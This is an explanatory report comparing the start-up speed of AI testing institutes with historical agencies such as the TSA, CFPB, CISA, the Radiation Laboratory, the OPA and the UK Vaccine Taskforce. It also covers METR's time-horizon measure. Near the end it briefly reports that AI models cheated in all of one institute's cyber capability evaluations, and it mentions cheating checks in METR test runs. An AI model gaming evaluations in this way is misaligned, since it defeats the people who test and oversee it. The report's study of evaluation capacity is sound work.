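### The CFPB's year inside the Treasury

The CFPB's launch was less rushed. President Barack Obama signed its founding law, the Dodd-Frank Act, on 21 July 2010, after the financial crisis. Seven federal agencies had shared the job of protecting consumers from unfair loans, credit cards and other financial products. The law let the Treasury secretary choose when most of their powers would move to the new bureau, normally within a year, and he chose 21 July 2011.

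In the months in between, the bureau was a team inside the Treasury. Elizabeth Warren, the Harvard law professor who had proposed such an agency, led the preparations from September 2010. Her staff could recruit, plan inspections and talk to banks before they had to supervise anyone. In May 2011 they published drafts of a simpler mortgage form for public comment. The CFPB could do much of its planning first, whereas the TSA had tried to plan and hire at the same time.

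The CFPB's director could request funds from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, without an annual vote in Congress. The limit on these requests rose from 10% of the Reserve's 2009 operating expenses in the first year to 12% in the third. In fiscal 2011 it was about $500 million, more than the bureau could sensibly spend while it was still small, and the bureau used roughly a third.

The law also exempted the CFPB from the ordinary federal pay scale and required pay and benefits at least comparable to those at the Federal Reserve Board. This helped the bureau compete with banks and better-paying regulators for examiners, lawyers and economists. Many of its first examiners transferred from the agencies whose powers it took over. They already knew how to inspect a bank, and most of the consumer protection laws they enforced predated the bureau. The bureau had about 750 employees at the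 end of 2011 and nearly 1,000 in autumn 2012.

The bureau began supervising banks with more than $10 billion in assets on the day of the transfer, but it still had no director. Senate Republicans refused to confirm one unless Congress changed the bureau's structure. The inspectors general of the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had concluded in January 2011 that without a confirmed director the bureau could use the powers it inherited but not some of its new ones. The powers it could not use included supervision of payday lenders, mortgage brokers and other companies that were not banks, which had not previously faced regular federal inspections.

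Obama appointed Richard Cordray in January 2012, while he considered the Senate to be in recess. The bureau started its programme for these companies the next day, almost 18 months after the law passed. The appointment remained open to legal challenge until the Senate confirmed Cordray in July 2013. Faster hiring would not have shortened the delay, because it was caused by the lack of a Senate vote.

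The CFPB took its first public enforcement action in July 2012, two years after the law passed. Its examiners had found that call centres working for Capital One misled credit card customers into buying extra products such as payment protection. The bank agreed to refund about $140 million to two million customers and pay the bureau a $25 million penalty. The inspection visibly changed a company's behaviour, which outsiders have rarely been able to show for a test of an AI model. In October 2012, the bureau published its first general report on its examiners' findings.

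Speed and independent funding caused problems at the CFPB too, though smaller ones than at the TSA. In 2014 the inspector general that covers the bureau reviewed the expensive renovation of its headquarters and found no sound business case for funding it. The bureau had committed to the project while still developing its rules for large investments. Its critics in Congress cited the renovation as evidence that an agency with its own source of funding needed closer control.

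### CISA's first day

CISA began on 16 November 2018, when President Donald Trump signed a law that renamed and reorganised the National Protection and Programs Directorate, a part of DHS since 2007. The directorate helped protect federal computer networks and advised the owners of power stations, water systems and other essential services.

On its first day, CISA had the directorate's staff, offices, budget and contracts. Christopher Krebs, who had led the directorate, became its director. The law gave CISA a clearer name and made it an operational agency within DHS, comparable in rank to the TSA. It had divisions for cybersecurity, infrastructure security and emergency communications. The law did not bring a large new workforce, and DHS had not yet opened its separate pay system for cyber specialists.

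On 22 January 2019, 67 days after the law was signed, CISA issued its first emergency directive, which ordered civilian federal agencies to protect the records that direct internet traffic to their websites. Attackers had been changing such records to intercept traffic. CISA could act this quickly because Congress had given DHS the necessary powers years earlier and the directorate's analysts were already at work. A newly founded agency could hardly have found the problem, written the instructions and established its authority over other departments in that time.

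Changing the organisation took much longer. Some of the directorate's tasks did not fit the new agency. The Federal Protective Service, which guards government buildings, moved to another part of DHS in 2019. CISA then planned to finish a three-phase reorganisation by December 2020.

GAO reviewed the work in March 2021. CISA had finished the first two phases but only 37 of the 94 tasks in the third, and 42 of the remaining 57 were overdue. The unfinished tasks included deciding which functions were essential to the agency's mission and planning what staff it needed. Companies and other partners told GAO they were unsure whom to contact or what had changed. GAO made 11 recommendations.

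CISA therefore operated for more than two years before it had settled how its parts fitted together. Because the inherited teams could continue their old work, the delay did less damage than it would have at a new agency, but the reorganisation was also easier to postpone. CISA could miss its internal deadlines without the public noticing, whereas the TSA would have had to close checkpoints if it had failed to hire screeners.

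### The three timetables

Some of the milestones used for AI testing bodies do not apply to these agencies. For example, the TSA runs checkpoints itself, so it never needed an access agreement. The table gives the closest equivalents and counts intervals from the signing of each founding law.

| Milestone | TSA | CFPB | CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding law | 19 November 2001 | 21 July 2010 | 16 November 2018 |
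| Start of main operations | 3 months | 12 months | Same day |
| 30 specialist staff | Within 7 months | Within 12 months | Same day, all inherited |
| Access to the organisations it checks | Does not apply | 12 months for large banks, almost 18 for other companies | Same day, under existing powers and agreements |
| First work under its own name | 6 months: federal screeners at Baltimore/Washington | 12 months: supervision of large banks | 2 months: emergency directive |
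| First published findings from its examinations | Does not apply | 27 months | Does not apply |
| First enforcement after an examination | Does not apply | 24 months | Does not apply |
| Planned workforce or structure in place | 12 months for passenger screeners | No comparable deadline | Unfinished after 27 months |

CISA looks fastest on the measures at the top of the table and slowest on those at the bottom. The TSA's 12 months are the most impressive interval because it filled most of its posts with new recruits, but the figure excludes background checks, which took almost another year. The CFPB took longer than the other two to begin its main work, which gave it time to assemble examiners and procedures before it took responsibility for the banks.

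## Wartime and pandemic benchmarks: the Radiation Laboratory, the Office of Price Administration and the UK Vaccine Taskforce

Wars and epidemics remove many obstacles that slow new public bodies. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) assembled physicists to develop radar in 1940. The Office of Price Administration (OPA) controlled prices and rationed goods across the United States during the Second World War. The UK Vaccine Taskforce, the stated model for Britain's AI taskforce, bought COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 before anyone knew whether they would work. An AI testing body can copy how these bodies were organised, but it cannot recreate the emergencies that gave them money, recruits and unusual freedom.

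### Eight weeks to a working radar

In June 1940, as France fell to Germany, the engineer Vannevar Bush took President Franklin Roosevelt a one-page proposal to put civilian scientists to work on weapons. Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) on 27 June. *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) reports that the committee's eight members were its only staff at first and had no precedent to follow. Its money came from the president's discretionary budget, so it did not have to wait for Congress.

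Radar finds ships and aircraft by the radio waves they reflect. Microwaves, which are very short radio waves, allow antennas small enough to fit on an aircraft, but the best American generator produced only about one watt at a wavelength of ten centimetres. In September a British mission brought over the cavity magnetron, which produced about 15,000 watts. The NDRC's microwave specialists concluded they needed a central laboratory to exploit it. MIT agreed to host the laboratory on 17 October, the committee approved a $455,000 contract eight days later, and the staff held their first meeting on 11 November.

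The founders recruited through people they knew. Ernest Lawrence, who ran a nuclear physics laboratory at Berkeley, turned down the post of director but persuaded colleagues across the country to join. About 600 scientists were in Boston for a physics conference at the end of October, and the founders briefed some two dozen recruits over lunch. By mid-December, five weeks after the first meeting, about 30 physicists were at work.

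The Radiation Laboratory team had set a deadline of early January 1941 to build a working radar. On 4 January, less than eight weeks after the first meeting, a test set on an MIT roof picked up echoes from the Boston skyline. It used separate antennas to send and receive, which would not have worked in an aircraft. Within a week the team had a version with a single antenna. A set first flew on 10 March, and later that month one detected surfaced submarines three miles away.

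Getting the laboratory's radar sets into service took much longer. Army bombers began using them to hunt submarines off the American coast in about spring 1942, roughly a year and a half after the laboratory opened. One reason was that a factory could copy a prototype exactly and still produce a set that performed badly, so engineers often had to redesign the equipment for production. The laboratory also had to teach manufacturers how to work with microwaves. It arranged for the armed forces to get small batches of new equipment before the factories were ready.

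The laboratory's size at its peak says little about how it achieved its first results.

| Date | People | Laboratory and office space |
|---|---|---|
| November 1940 | about 20 scientists | 10,000 sq ft |
| Mid-December 1940 | about 30 physicists | – |
| Early 1942 | – | 111,000 sq ft |
| August 1945 | 3,897, including 1,189 scientists and engineers | over 400,000 sq ft |

Fewer than a third of the employees in 1945 were scientists or engineers. The others included mechanics, draughtsmen, technicians and secretaries. Gross and Sampat put peak employment slightly higher, at more than 4,000.

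### The research contract

The NDRC needed a way to use scientists without making them civil servants, a problem the AI institutes faced 80 years later. At its first meeting, on 2 July 1940, it decided to pay universities and companies for research instead of doing the work itself. Gross and Sampat call this radical, because earlier plans for large-scale government support had stalled over how to reconcile scientists' freedom with taxpayers' right to know where their money went.

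The committee usually began with a military problem and looked for an institution that could work on it. Since nobody could promise a discovery, the contract described the research but did not demand a particular device by a particular date, so the government was in effect buying researchers' time and skill. The two sides could amend the contract as the war changed. The university employed the staff, provided the buildings and kept the accounts. The government repaid the university's costs, including a share of overheads, on a principle of "no gain, no loss". The government also owned the Radiation Laboratory's inventions.

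This arrangement let MIT take on people from 69 academic institutions without putting them through government recruitment. Disputes over pay persisted. Physicists on leave from a university received salaries based on their university pay, while recruits from industry earned more. The differences grew so large that in 1942 the administrators, fearing a collapse in morale, introduced selective merit increases.

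The contracts also allowed a small agency to direct a large programme. In June 1941 Roosevelt placed the NDRC under a new Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), led by Bush. Prologue Magazine says the new office was responsible for developing equipment as well as research. At its peak it had 1,500 personnel, 850 of them full-time and paid, but it spent more than $536 million through over 2,500 contracts and engaged tens of thousands of scientists.

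The office's approach had drawbacks. It chose institutions that were already strong, so ten states received 90% of the money. The people awarding contracts also came from the institutions that wanted them. For example, Karl Compton, MIT's president, sat on the NDRC and had to withdraw from the formal decision to place the laboratory at MIT.

The war explains much of this growth. The OSRD's budget rose from $6.2 million in 1940–41 to $142.5 million in 1942–43, an increase few peacetime legislatures would approve. Irvin Stewart, who wrote the office's administrative history, thought the crisis had made "the best scientific talent of the country" available. The physicists normally worked for universities, which did not try to outbid the government as AI companies do today. But in spring 1944, draft officials in Massachusetts demanded 50 of the laboratory's men, and Bush had to intervene to keep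 them.

The Radiation Laboratory's first 30 physicists joined a year before the United States entered the war, when the laboratory had only its initial contract. Their early success owed more to personal networks, a host that could provide rooms immediately, and a narrow task with an obvious test. They knew a radar set worked when it picked up an echo, whereas an AI tester who fails to find a dangerous ability has no comparable proof that the test worked. The physicists also started with the magnetron, and even good management would not have produced a microwave radar by January 1941 without it.

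Bush gave most credit to the office's independence. In his 1968 foreword to its official history, Baxter's *Scientists Against Time*, he wrote that the office reported directly to Roosevelt, who did not interfere, and that temporary staff could take risks that permanent officials could not. Bush was praising an organisation he had led, but its willingness to back unlikely ideas is well documented. One such idea was the proximity fuze, a radio set small enough to fit in an artillery shell and tough enough to survive being fired, which detonated the shell near a target.

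### Price rules before price inspectors

The Office of Price Administration (OPA) needed to influence every shop in the country, which no team of experts could do alone. Roosevelt's administration had a small group of advisers on prices from May 1940, turned it into an agency under the economist Leon Henderson in April 1941, and renamed it the OPA on 28 August.

Henderson's staff published their first schedule of maximum prices, for second-hand machine tools, in February 1941. They relied on publicity and persuasion to make sellers comply. Congress gave the OPA firm legal authority and penalties to enforce its prices 11 months later, when it passed the Emergency Price Control Act at the end of January 1942.

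Rationing began just as abruptly. Japan's advance threatened America's supply of natural rubber, and on 11 December 1941, four days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the OPA stopped the sale of new tyres. By 5 January it had 7,500 local boards ready to decide who could buy them. Each had three volunteer members, so the agency had recruited about 22,500 people in 25 days. Each board received a monthly quota based on the number of vehicles registered in its area and applied the OPA's rules to each request.

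The ban on tyre sales made this speed possible. It required one order and almost no staff, and it protected the stock while local officials found people for the boards. The OPA also saved time by using existing institutions. When sugar rationing began in spring 1942, schoolteachers registered more than 100 million people for ration books.

The agency took a similar approach in its broadest price rule, issued on 28 April 1942, which ordered most sellers to charge no more than their highest price in March. If a grocer's highest price for a pound of coffee that month was 30 cents, 30 cents became the legal maximum. Officials did not have to work out a fair price for each of millions of products, because every shop could find its limits in its own records.

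But a shop that had delayed a price rise had a lower ceiling than one that had already raised its prices. Customers could not easily tell what a shop was allowed to charge, and inspectors had to examine each shop's records. In 1943 the OPA began to publish ceilings for common groceries in dollars and cents, which shoppers could check for themselves. These lists took much more work to produce, but by then the agency had more staff.

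At its peak the OPA probably had around 60,000 paid employees. Well over 100,000 volunteers helped, many at about 5,500 local boards. The official consumer price index rose slowly between spring 1943 and the end of the war, although it left out black-market sales and some of the decline in the quality of goods.

The war inspired the volunteers' patriotism and gave the agency much of its authority. Congress restricted legal challenges by requiring a business that objected to a price rule to protest to the OPA first and then go to a special court, which could not suspend the rule while it considered the case. A peacetime regulator rarely has such protection.

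The OPA deliberately started with crude rules that people could follow without an inspector, then refined them as its staff grew. The EU has done something similar with AI, applying duties to developers a year before the Commission could enforce them. The OPA's volunteer boards are harder to copy, because a local shopkeeper could judge whether a doctor needed new tyres but not whether a model might help someone make a pathogen.

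### Buying vaccines before they worked

Britain set up the Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020 because ministers doubted that the civil service had all the knowledge it needed to secure a vaccine quickly. Its chair, the venture capitalist Kate Bingham, started in May. The taskforce was part of the business department, but she reported directly to the prime minister, Boris Johnson.

By December the team had the equivalent of 201.7 full-time staff, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020). About 80 of them, or 40%, came from outside the civil service. The taskforce found some through introductions by industry advisers and others through the government's existing agreements with consultancies, which offered secondments and short placements.

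In April, companies and universities around the world were working on about 190 possible vaccines. The taskforce ruled out any that could not enter clinical trials that year, which left about 50. It cut the list to 23 based on the likely immune response and whether each developer could deliver what it promised. Staff prioritised 12 of these for detailed checks, and the department opened commercial negotiations with six companies. In June it put the chance of getting a successful vaccine to the public on schedule at between 26% and 77%, so it bought several types in case some failed.

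| Developer | Contract signed in 2020 | Doses |
|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca and the University of Oxford | August | 100 million |
| Valneva | September | 60 million |
| Pfizer and BioNTech | October | 40 million |
| Novavax | October | 60 million |
| Moderna | November | 7 million |

The UK Vaccine Taskforce had its first contract about four months after its creation. The regulator approved the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December, and the first patients received it six days later, about eight months after the taskforce began.

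The five contracts were expected to cost £2.9 billion. They committed the government to paying £914 million in advance, and only one provided for a full refund if the regulator rejected the vaccine. In four, the government accepted unlimited liability for certain legal claims against the manufacturers. The UK Vaccine Taskforce (2020) defended these risks in a review of its own work, arguing that early deals had secured early doses and given the health service time to prepare. It had put Pfizer ahead of Moderna because Moderna was likely to deliver up to four months later.

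### Faster approvals and the auditors' criticisms

The taskforce's "delegated authority", which later became part of its reputation, was more limited than the phrase suggests. The Treasury raised the amount that the business department could spend on a single investment without Treasury approval from £70 million to £150 million. The Cabinet Office raised its own limit for commercial decisions from £10 million to £50 million. The Treasury made its change in September, after the department had signed the AstraZeneca contract. All five vaccine contracts went to a panel of four ministers set up to consider investments above the new Treasury limit.

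Large purchases moved faster mainly because officials and ministers reviewed them more quickly. The department's investment committee normally took four weeks to consider a proposal, but took seven to nine days for the taskforce's. Bringing the four ministers together in one panel saved more time. Every proposal still needed a full business case and a formal assessment by the official accountable for the money. The department had already used shorter reviews for Brexit-related projects before the pandemic.

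Gareth Davies, head of the National Audit Office, concluded that the government had "worked quickly and effectively" to secure access to vaccines. His auditors did not judge whether it had got good value for money, and they found several weaknesses:

- The taskforce did not score the vaccines on a common numerical scale, which made its choices harder to compare. Officials replied that ministers had to decide as information arrived.
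- The department had expected to spend up to £294 million on each vaccine. The five contracts cost almost twice that on average.
- The health bodies with the most experience of running vaccination programmes did not have regular senior representation on the taskforce's main board until September.
- The official responsible for the taskforce's performance started in June, but the government did not agree the details of the role until November.
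- By December, 38 people in the taskforce had registered at least one conflict of interest.

Some of the spending also saved little time. The government spent £93 million to expand a vaccine manufacturing centre and open it a year early, in summer 2021, but by August 2020 it expected to gain only two or three months.

A second audit, the National Audit Office's *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccination programme in England* (2022), cited an official estimate that vaccination may have prevented up to 128,000 deaths by the end of September 2021. The taskforce deserves only part of the credit, because scientists developed the vaccines and the health service administered them. But Civil Service World's *NAO lauds vaccine rollout but flags staff-fatigue concerns* reported that the auditors considered early supply crucial to the programme's success and praised the taskforce for its clear strategy.

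The pandemic gave the Vaccine Taskforce a budget that had reached £5.2 billion by September 2020, and it made large losses acceptable. If a vaccine failed, ministers could point out that a longer lockdown would have cost far more. The pandemic also attracted industry specialists who would probably not have joined the business department in a normal year. Companies were already racing to develop vaccines that the taskforce could buy.

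The taskforce used these advantages well because it was well designed. Public Health England normally bought a vaccine only after the regulator had approved it. The taskforce bought vaccines before approval and spread the risk across several technologies. It also brought together people who understood drug development and officials who knew how to get a decision through government.

### The stated model for the AI taskforce

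In April 2023 the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* presented the Foundation Model Taskforce as modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce's success. It noted that the government had first announced the AI taskforce in March, so intervals counted from that announcement are about a month longer than those counted from the April funding announcement.

The comparison with the Vaccine Taskforce fitted the April plan better than the June one. In April, the government wanted to spend the money on AI infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots within six months. Like the vaccine programme, this would have involved choosing suppliers and signing contracts. By 18 June, when the UK government published *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the emphasis had moved to safety research, but the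 new taskforce would still operate "with the same agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce.

The UK's AI taskforce copied several features of the Vaccine Taskforce. Hogarth, like Bingham, was an investor from outside government with direct access to the prime minister, and both taskforces mixed specialists with civil servants inside an existing department.

But faster spending approvals are most useful to a body that mainly buys things. The AI taskforce mainly needed researchers and access to models, which a quicker investment committee could not provide. The taskforce also had much less to offer companies. The Vaccine Taskforce could promise a manufacturer hundreds of millions of pounds for a product that had not yet been approved. Hogarth had £100 million in total, and the developers whose models he wanted to test already had customers and investors.

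## Comparing the timetables

Britain gave the first patients their injections eight months after creating the Vaccine Taskforce. Its AI taskforce began testing unreleased models less than eight months after Ian Hogarth became chair. The intervals are similar, but it is hard to judge whether the AI taskforce was fast without choosing a starting date and a set of earlier bodies for comparison.

The table shows how long each body took to reach each milestone from the starting date in the second column. "Specialists" are technical staff at the AI bodies, and screeners, examiners, physicists and similar experts elsewhere. A dash means the milestone has no close equivalent.

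| Body | Starting date | 30 specialists | Access or legal power | First main work | First public result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | June 2023, chair arrives | 11 months | Under 5 months | Under 8 months: pre-deployment test | 11 months: evaluation |
| US AISI | November 2023, announcement | Unknown | 10 months | Under 12 months: pre-deployment test | Over 12 months: evaluation |
| EU AI Office | June 2024, new units start | Unknown | Over 25 months | 26 months: information requests | No evaluation by December 2026 |
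| Japan | December 2023, announcement | Unknown | None confirmed | 9 months: guides | 9 months: the same guides |
| Singapore | May 2024, new title | Unknown | None confirmed | 6 months: joint test | 6 months: the same test |
| South Korea | May 2024, announcement | Unknown | None confirmed | 9 months: joint test | 9 months: the same test |
| Canada | April 2024, announcement | Unknown | None confirmed | 10 months: joint test | 10 months: the same test |
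| France | January 2025, founding | Unknown | None confirmed | 1 month: joint test | 1 month: the same test |
| India | January 2025, announcement | Unknown | None confirmed | None confirmed | None confirmed |
| TSA | November 2001, founding law | Within 7 months | 3 months | 6 months: first federal screeners | 12 months: hiring deadline met |
| CFPB | July 2010, founding law | Within 12 months | 12 months | 12 months: bank supervision | 24 months: refunds and a fine |
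| CISA | November 2018, founding law | Same day, inherited | Same day | 2 months: emergency directive | – |
| Radiation Laboratory | November 1940, first staff meeting | 5 weeks | – | Under 8 weeks: working radar | About 18 months: radar in service |
| OPA | April 1941, becomes an agency | Unknown | 9–10 months | About 9 months: tyre rationing | About 12 months: general price limits |
| Vaccine Taskforce | April 2020, creation | Within 8 months | – | 4 months: first contract | 8 months: first vaccinations |

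Britain appears to have published an evaluation sooner than the United States only because the starting dates differ. The British institute took about 13 months to publish one after the April 2023 funding announcement, slightly longer than the American institute took after its own announcement. Counting from the first leader's appointment, Britain took 11 months and the United States just over nine, because Elizabeth Kelly became director of the American institute only in February 2024.

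Britain started pre-deployment testing more than six months before the American institute had any access agreements. This head start probably helped the Americans too. In April 2024 the two governments agreed that their institutes would work together on tests and standards, according to the AI Safety Institute, and the British released Inspect for free the following month.

The EU AI Office's total of 26 months also depends on the starting date. It is measured from June 2024, when the office's new units began work, and would be 30 months if measured from the office's opening in February 2024.

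The shortest intervals in the table are the least informative, because France and Singapore built on work that had begun before their institutes existed.

### How quickly the teams doubled

Doubling times make it easier to compare growth at bodies of different sizes. The doubling time is the length of a period divided by the number of doublings in it, which is the base-2 logarithm of the final size divided by the starting size. UK AISI's technical staff grew from 1 to 30 in 11 months, which is 4.9 doublings, or one every 2.2 months. Over the next 15 months, the staff grew from 30 to about 90, which is 1.6 doublings, or one every 9.5 months.

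Hogarth's count of 23 researchers in February 2024 shows that the slowdown started before the team reached 30.

| Group | Period | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI technical staff | June 2023 to February 2024 | 1 to 23 | 1.7 months |
| UK AISI technical staff | February to May 2024 | 23 to just over 30 | About 9 months |
| UK AISI technical staff | May 2024 to August 2025 | 30 to about 90 | 9.5 months |
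| EU staff implementing the AI Act | December 2024 to July 2026 | About 30 to 71 | About 16 months |
| TSA passenger screeners | June to November 2002 | 1,248 to over 44,000 | 1.1 months |
| Radiation Laboratory scientists and engineers | November 1940 to August 1945 | About 20 to 1,189 | 9.7 months |

The British institute's fastest growth therefore ended within eight months of Hogarth's arrival, after which the team grew at a fairly constant rate for a year and a half. The 2.2-month figure is an average of the two phases and doesn't fit either very well.

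The doubling time also depends heavily on the starting number, because a team of one doubles with a single hire. If the count had started at two people, the doubling time for the first 11 months would have been 2.8 months. Hiring sped up in absolute terms, from 2.6 people a month before May 2024 to four a month afterwards. No expert team could have kept up the early doubling rate, since another 15 months of it would have brought the team to about 3,100 researchers.

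The TSA doubled its number of screeners almost every month, starting from more than a thousand. The Radiation Laboratory's average rate is close to UK AISI's later rate, but the laboratory sustained it for almost five years. The European figure is the least certain, because Axel Voss's count of people implementing the Act in 2024 may not cover the same jobs as the Commission's count of two units in 2026.

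### AI progress by the length of tasks

UK AISI also had to keep up with the models it tested. The best-known measure of the models' progress comes from METR, the non-profit, then named ARC Evals, that helped the British taskforce in 2023. METR estimates the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the "50% time horizon" as the task length at which an AI agent is expected to succeed half the time.

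METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve on which the agent's chance of success falls as the human time rises:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

*t* is the time a human needs, *h* is the agent's time horizon and *b* determines how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, the agent has a one-half chance of success. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures difficulty, and when an agent can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person.

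METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which estimated that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using more tasks and newer models, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 196.5 days for the full period and 130.8 days (4.3 months) for models released since 2023. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relayed an MIT Technology Review article, gave a doubling time of four months.

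At that rate, the length of the tasks would have grown about 13-fold in the 15 months in which the British technical staff tripled. In the 11 months before, the staff grew 30-fold, while the length of the tasks would have grown less than sevenfold. Over the whole 26 months, the staff grew about 90-fold and the length of the tasks would have grown by about as much. Depending on the period chosen, one could argue that the institute fell behind AI, outpaced it or kept up with it.

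Comparing headcount with the horizon, a measure of what a model can do, can't show whether testing bodies have kept pace with the models, because nobody knows how many more testers a government needs when the horizon doubles. A single engineer can run an automated test on ten models, but finding a way around one model's safeguards may take a whole team.

Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder to achieve than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking a person two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Moving from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

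The doubling time has held up well to checks of the arithmetic. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post by ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including their failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

It is more doubtful that the trend describes ordinary work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can score, and METR acknowledges that they are "cleaner" than most paid work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that the sample of people who set the human times is small and biased. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared the trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google. He found that the length of real research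 tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

The measure is more useful as a guide to how fast tests go out of date. METR released an enlarged set of tasks in January 2026, but by May it warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable because too few of the tasks were hard enough for the newest models. Replacing the tasks is laborious, since three human attempts at a 32-hour task take 96 hours of skilled work, compared with six hours for a two-hour task. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and used much longer and more open-ended tasks.

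Running the tests also takes time. METR's roughly 1,000 attempts per model should take about a day, but broken software and checks for cheating usually extend the work to at least one or two weeks. METR has limited capacity and doesn't try to measure every model.

AI may eventually take over some of this work, but as of November 2026 it could not design useful tests, so governments still need people who can. When METR asked models to propose new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America.

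### Choosing a fair comparison

Whether a new agency seems fast or slow depends on its reference class, the set of past cases people compare it with. Compared with the TSA, every AI testing body looks tiny and slow. In their first years, the TSA hired more than 44,000 passenger screeners, while the American AI institute signed two access agreements and tested one model before its release.

The TSA is a poor guide to how fast an AI institute could have hired, because its founding law defined the job and it could recruit from a far larger pool. The institutes also had an advantage over the TSA, because missing a target did not risk closing airports. Most had no rules to enforce, and they could choose which models to test.

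The Radiation Laboratory and the Vaccine Taskforce are closer parallels to the British and American institutes. They too began as small teams of specialists inside an existing organisation and did not regulate companies. UK AISI was not especially fast by comparison. The laboratory had 30 physicists after five weeks. The Vaccine Taskforce had about 80 people from outside the civil service after eight months, while UK AISI had 23 technical researchers at the same age. Both earlier bodies recruited in an emergency, so some of the gap reflects their circumstances rather than poor management of UK AISI.

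The CFPB is the best match for the EU AI Office, since both prepared for a long time before they received their main powers. The CFPB began supervising large banks a year after its founding law, and won refunds for consumers a year after that. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and the office sent its first formal questions almost 25 months later. However, the CFPB had an easier start because it inherited examiners and worked mostly with existing laws.

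Among the AI bodies, Britain's was the first to test an unreleased model and is the only one known to have had 30 technical staff within a year. Seven of the nine AI bodies in the table have no confirmed pre-deployment test. The claim that governments built AI testing bodies unusually fast therefore depends mostly on Britain, which was fast only compared with the other AI bodies.

### The bias towards famous launches

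The historical cases may set an unfair standard, because people remember the Radiation Laboratory and the Vaccine Taskforce for their speed. The table would not include a wartime laboratory that failed to build a working radar.

The bias can be large. Suppose that governments set up 100 agencies, and that 20 of them finish their first major task in less than a year while the other 80 take more than a year. A new body that takes exactly a year is faster than 80% of them. But if historians write about only ten of the fast agencies and five of the slow ones, the new body is faster than only a third of the agencies they cover.

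The objection is right that a slower start than the Radiation Laboratory's does not make UK AISI slow for a public body. Showing that it was either slow or unusually fast would require a broad sample of new agencies, including forgotten ones, which this comparison lacks. The nine AI bodies are a fairer group in this respect, since they include institutes that achieved little as well as those that became well known. But they all started within about two years, during the same rush of interest in AI, so they cannot show how governments normally perform.

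### Separate clocks for testers and regulators

Another objection is that the EU AI Office should not be in the same table as UK AISI, because the office is a regulator. Transformer counted well over 100 responsibilities for it, from checking compliance to imposing fines. A research team can publish a rough early result and improve it later, but a regulator that acts on a weak test may lose in court.

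Lawmakers fixed the date for EU enforcement to begin, which is a good reason to ignore the gap between Britain's eight months and the EU's 26. Even a perfectly staffed AI Office could not have sent a binding request much before August 2026. A better measure of a regulator's speed is how long it takes to use its powers once they take effect. The AI Office took 22 days, the CFPB started supervising large banks on the day its powers took effect, and CISA issued its first directive after 67 days, using inherited powers.

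But the law did not stop the office from hiring during those two years, and a regulator's recruitment can fairly be compared with a research institute's. The enforcement date does not explain, for example, why the office took 19 months to find a lead scientific adviser. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute accepted that many UK AISI staff could concentrate on advanced models without regulatory duties, but told Transformer that it was "hard to understand why the EU AI Office is much less ambitious".

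### How much depended on the companies

Access dates may reflect the actions of AI companies more than those of governments, because an institute with a full team of testers can still be waiting for a developer to hand over a model. In the United States, nearly 12 months passed between the institute's announcement and the release of the first model it tested. Anthropic and OpenAI signed their agreements ten months into that period, and the institute did its testing in the remaining eight weeks.

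A testing body also does not need to belong to a government to get access to AI companies. ARC Evals had tested unreleased models before Britain had a taskforce. In 2026 four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's work, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic has also promised six METR staff access similar to an employee's. However, the company decided what the public could see and redacted the most important evidence from METR's report.

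Governments still affected how soon testing began. At Bletchley in November 2023, the same companies made the same pledge to Britain and the United States. British testers were working on unreleased models about three months later, while the Americans had to wait at least ten months. The companies' general willingness to cooperate cannot explain that gap. Britain already had a team of testers by February 2024, when the American institute was just getting its first director. Even if a developer had offered the institute a model that winter, it would have had hardly anyone to do the testing.

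By 2026 the country where the developers are based had gained the advantage. Britain's team, though much larger, could not test Mythos 5.1 before its release.

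## Measuring capacity beyond headcount

A large team cannot test a model that its developer withholds, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. Headcount also doesn't measure how much work goes into each test. The Institute for Progress points out that evaluators may have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether it solved a problem properly or failed because the question was flawed. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A team that only collects scores can therefore test more models than a team of the same size that also reads the reasoning, but it learns less about them.

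### Eight measures of capacity

A fuller scorecard needs eight measures, most of which outsiders can observe at least in part.

| Measure | What to record | Where outsiders can look | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | People who build or run evaluations | Annual accounts, parliamentary answers, team pages | Totals that include policy staff |
| Yearly budget | Money available in one year | Spending laws, departmental accounts | Multi-year totals, loans |
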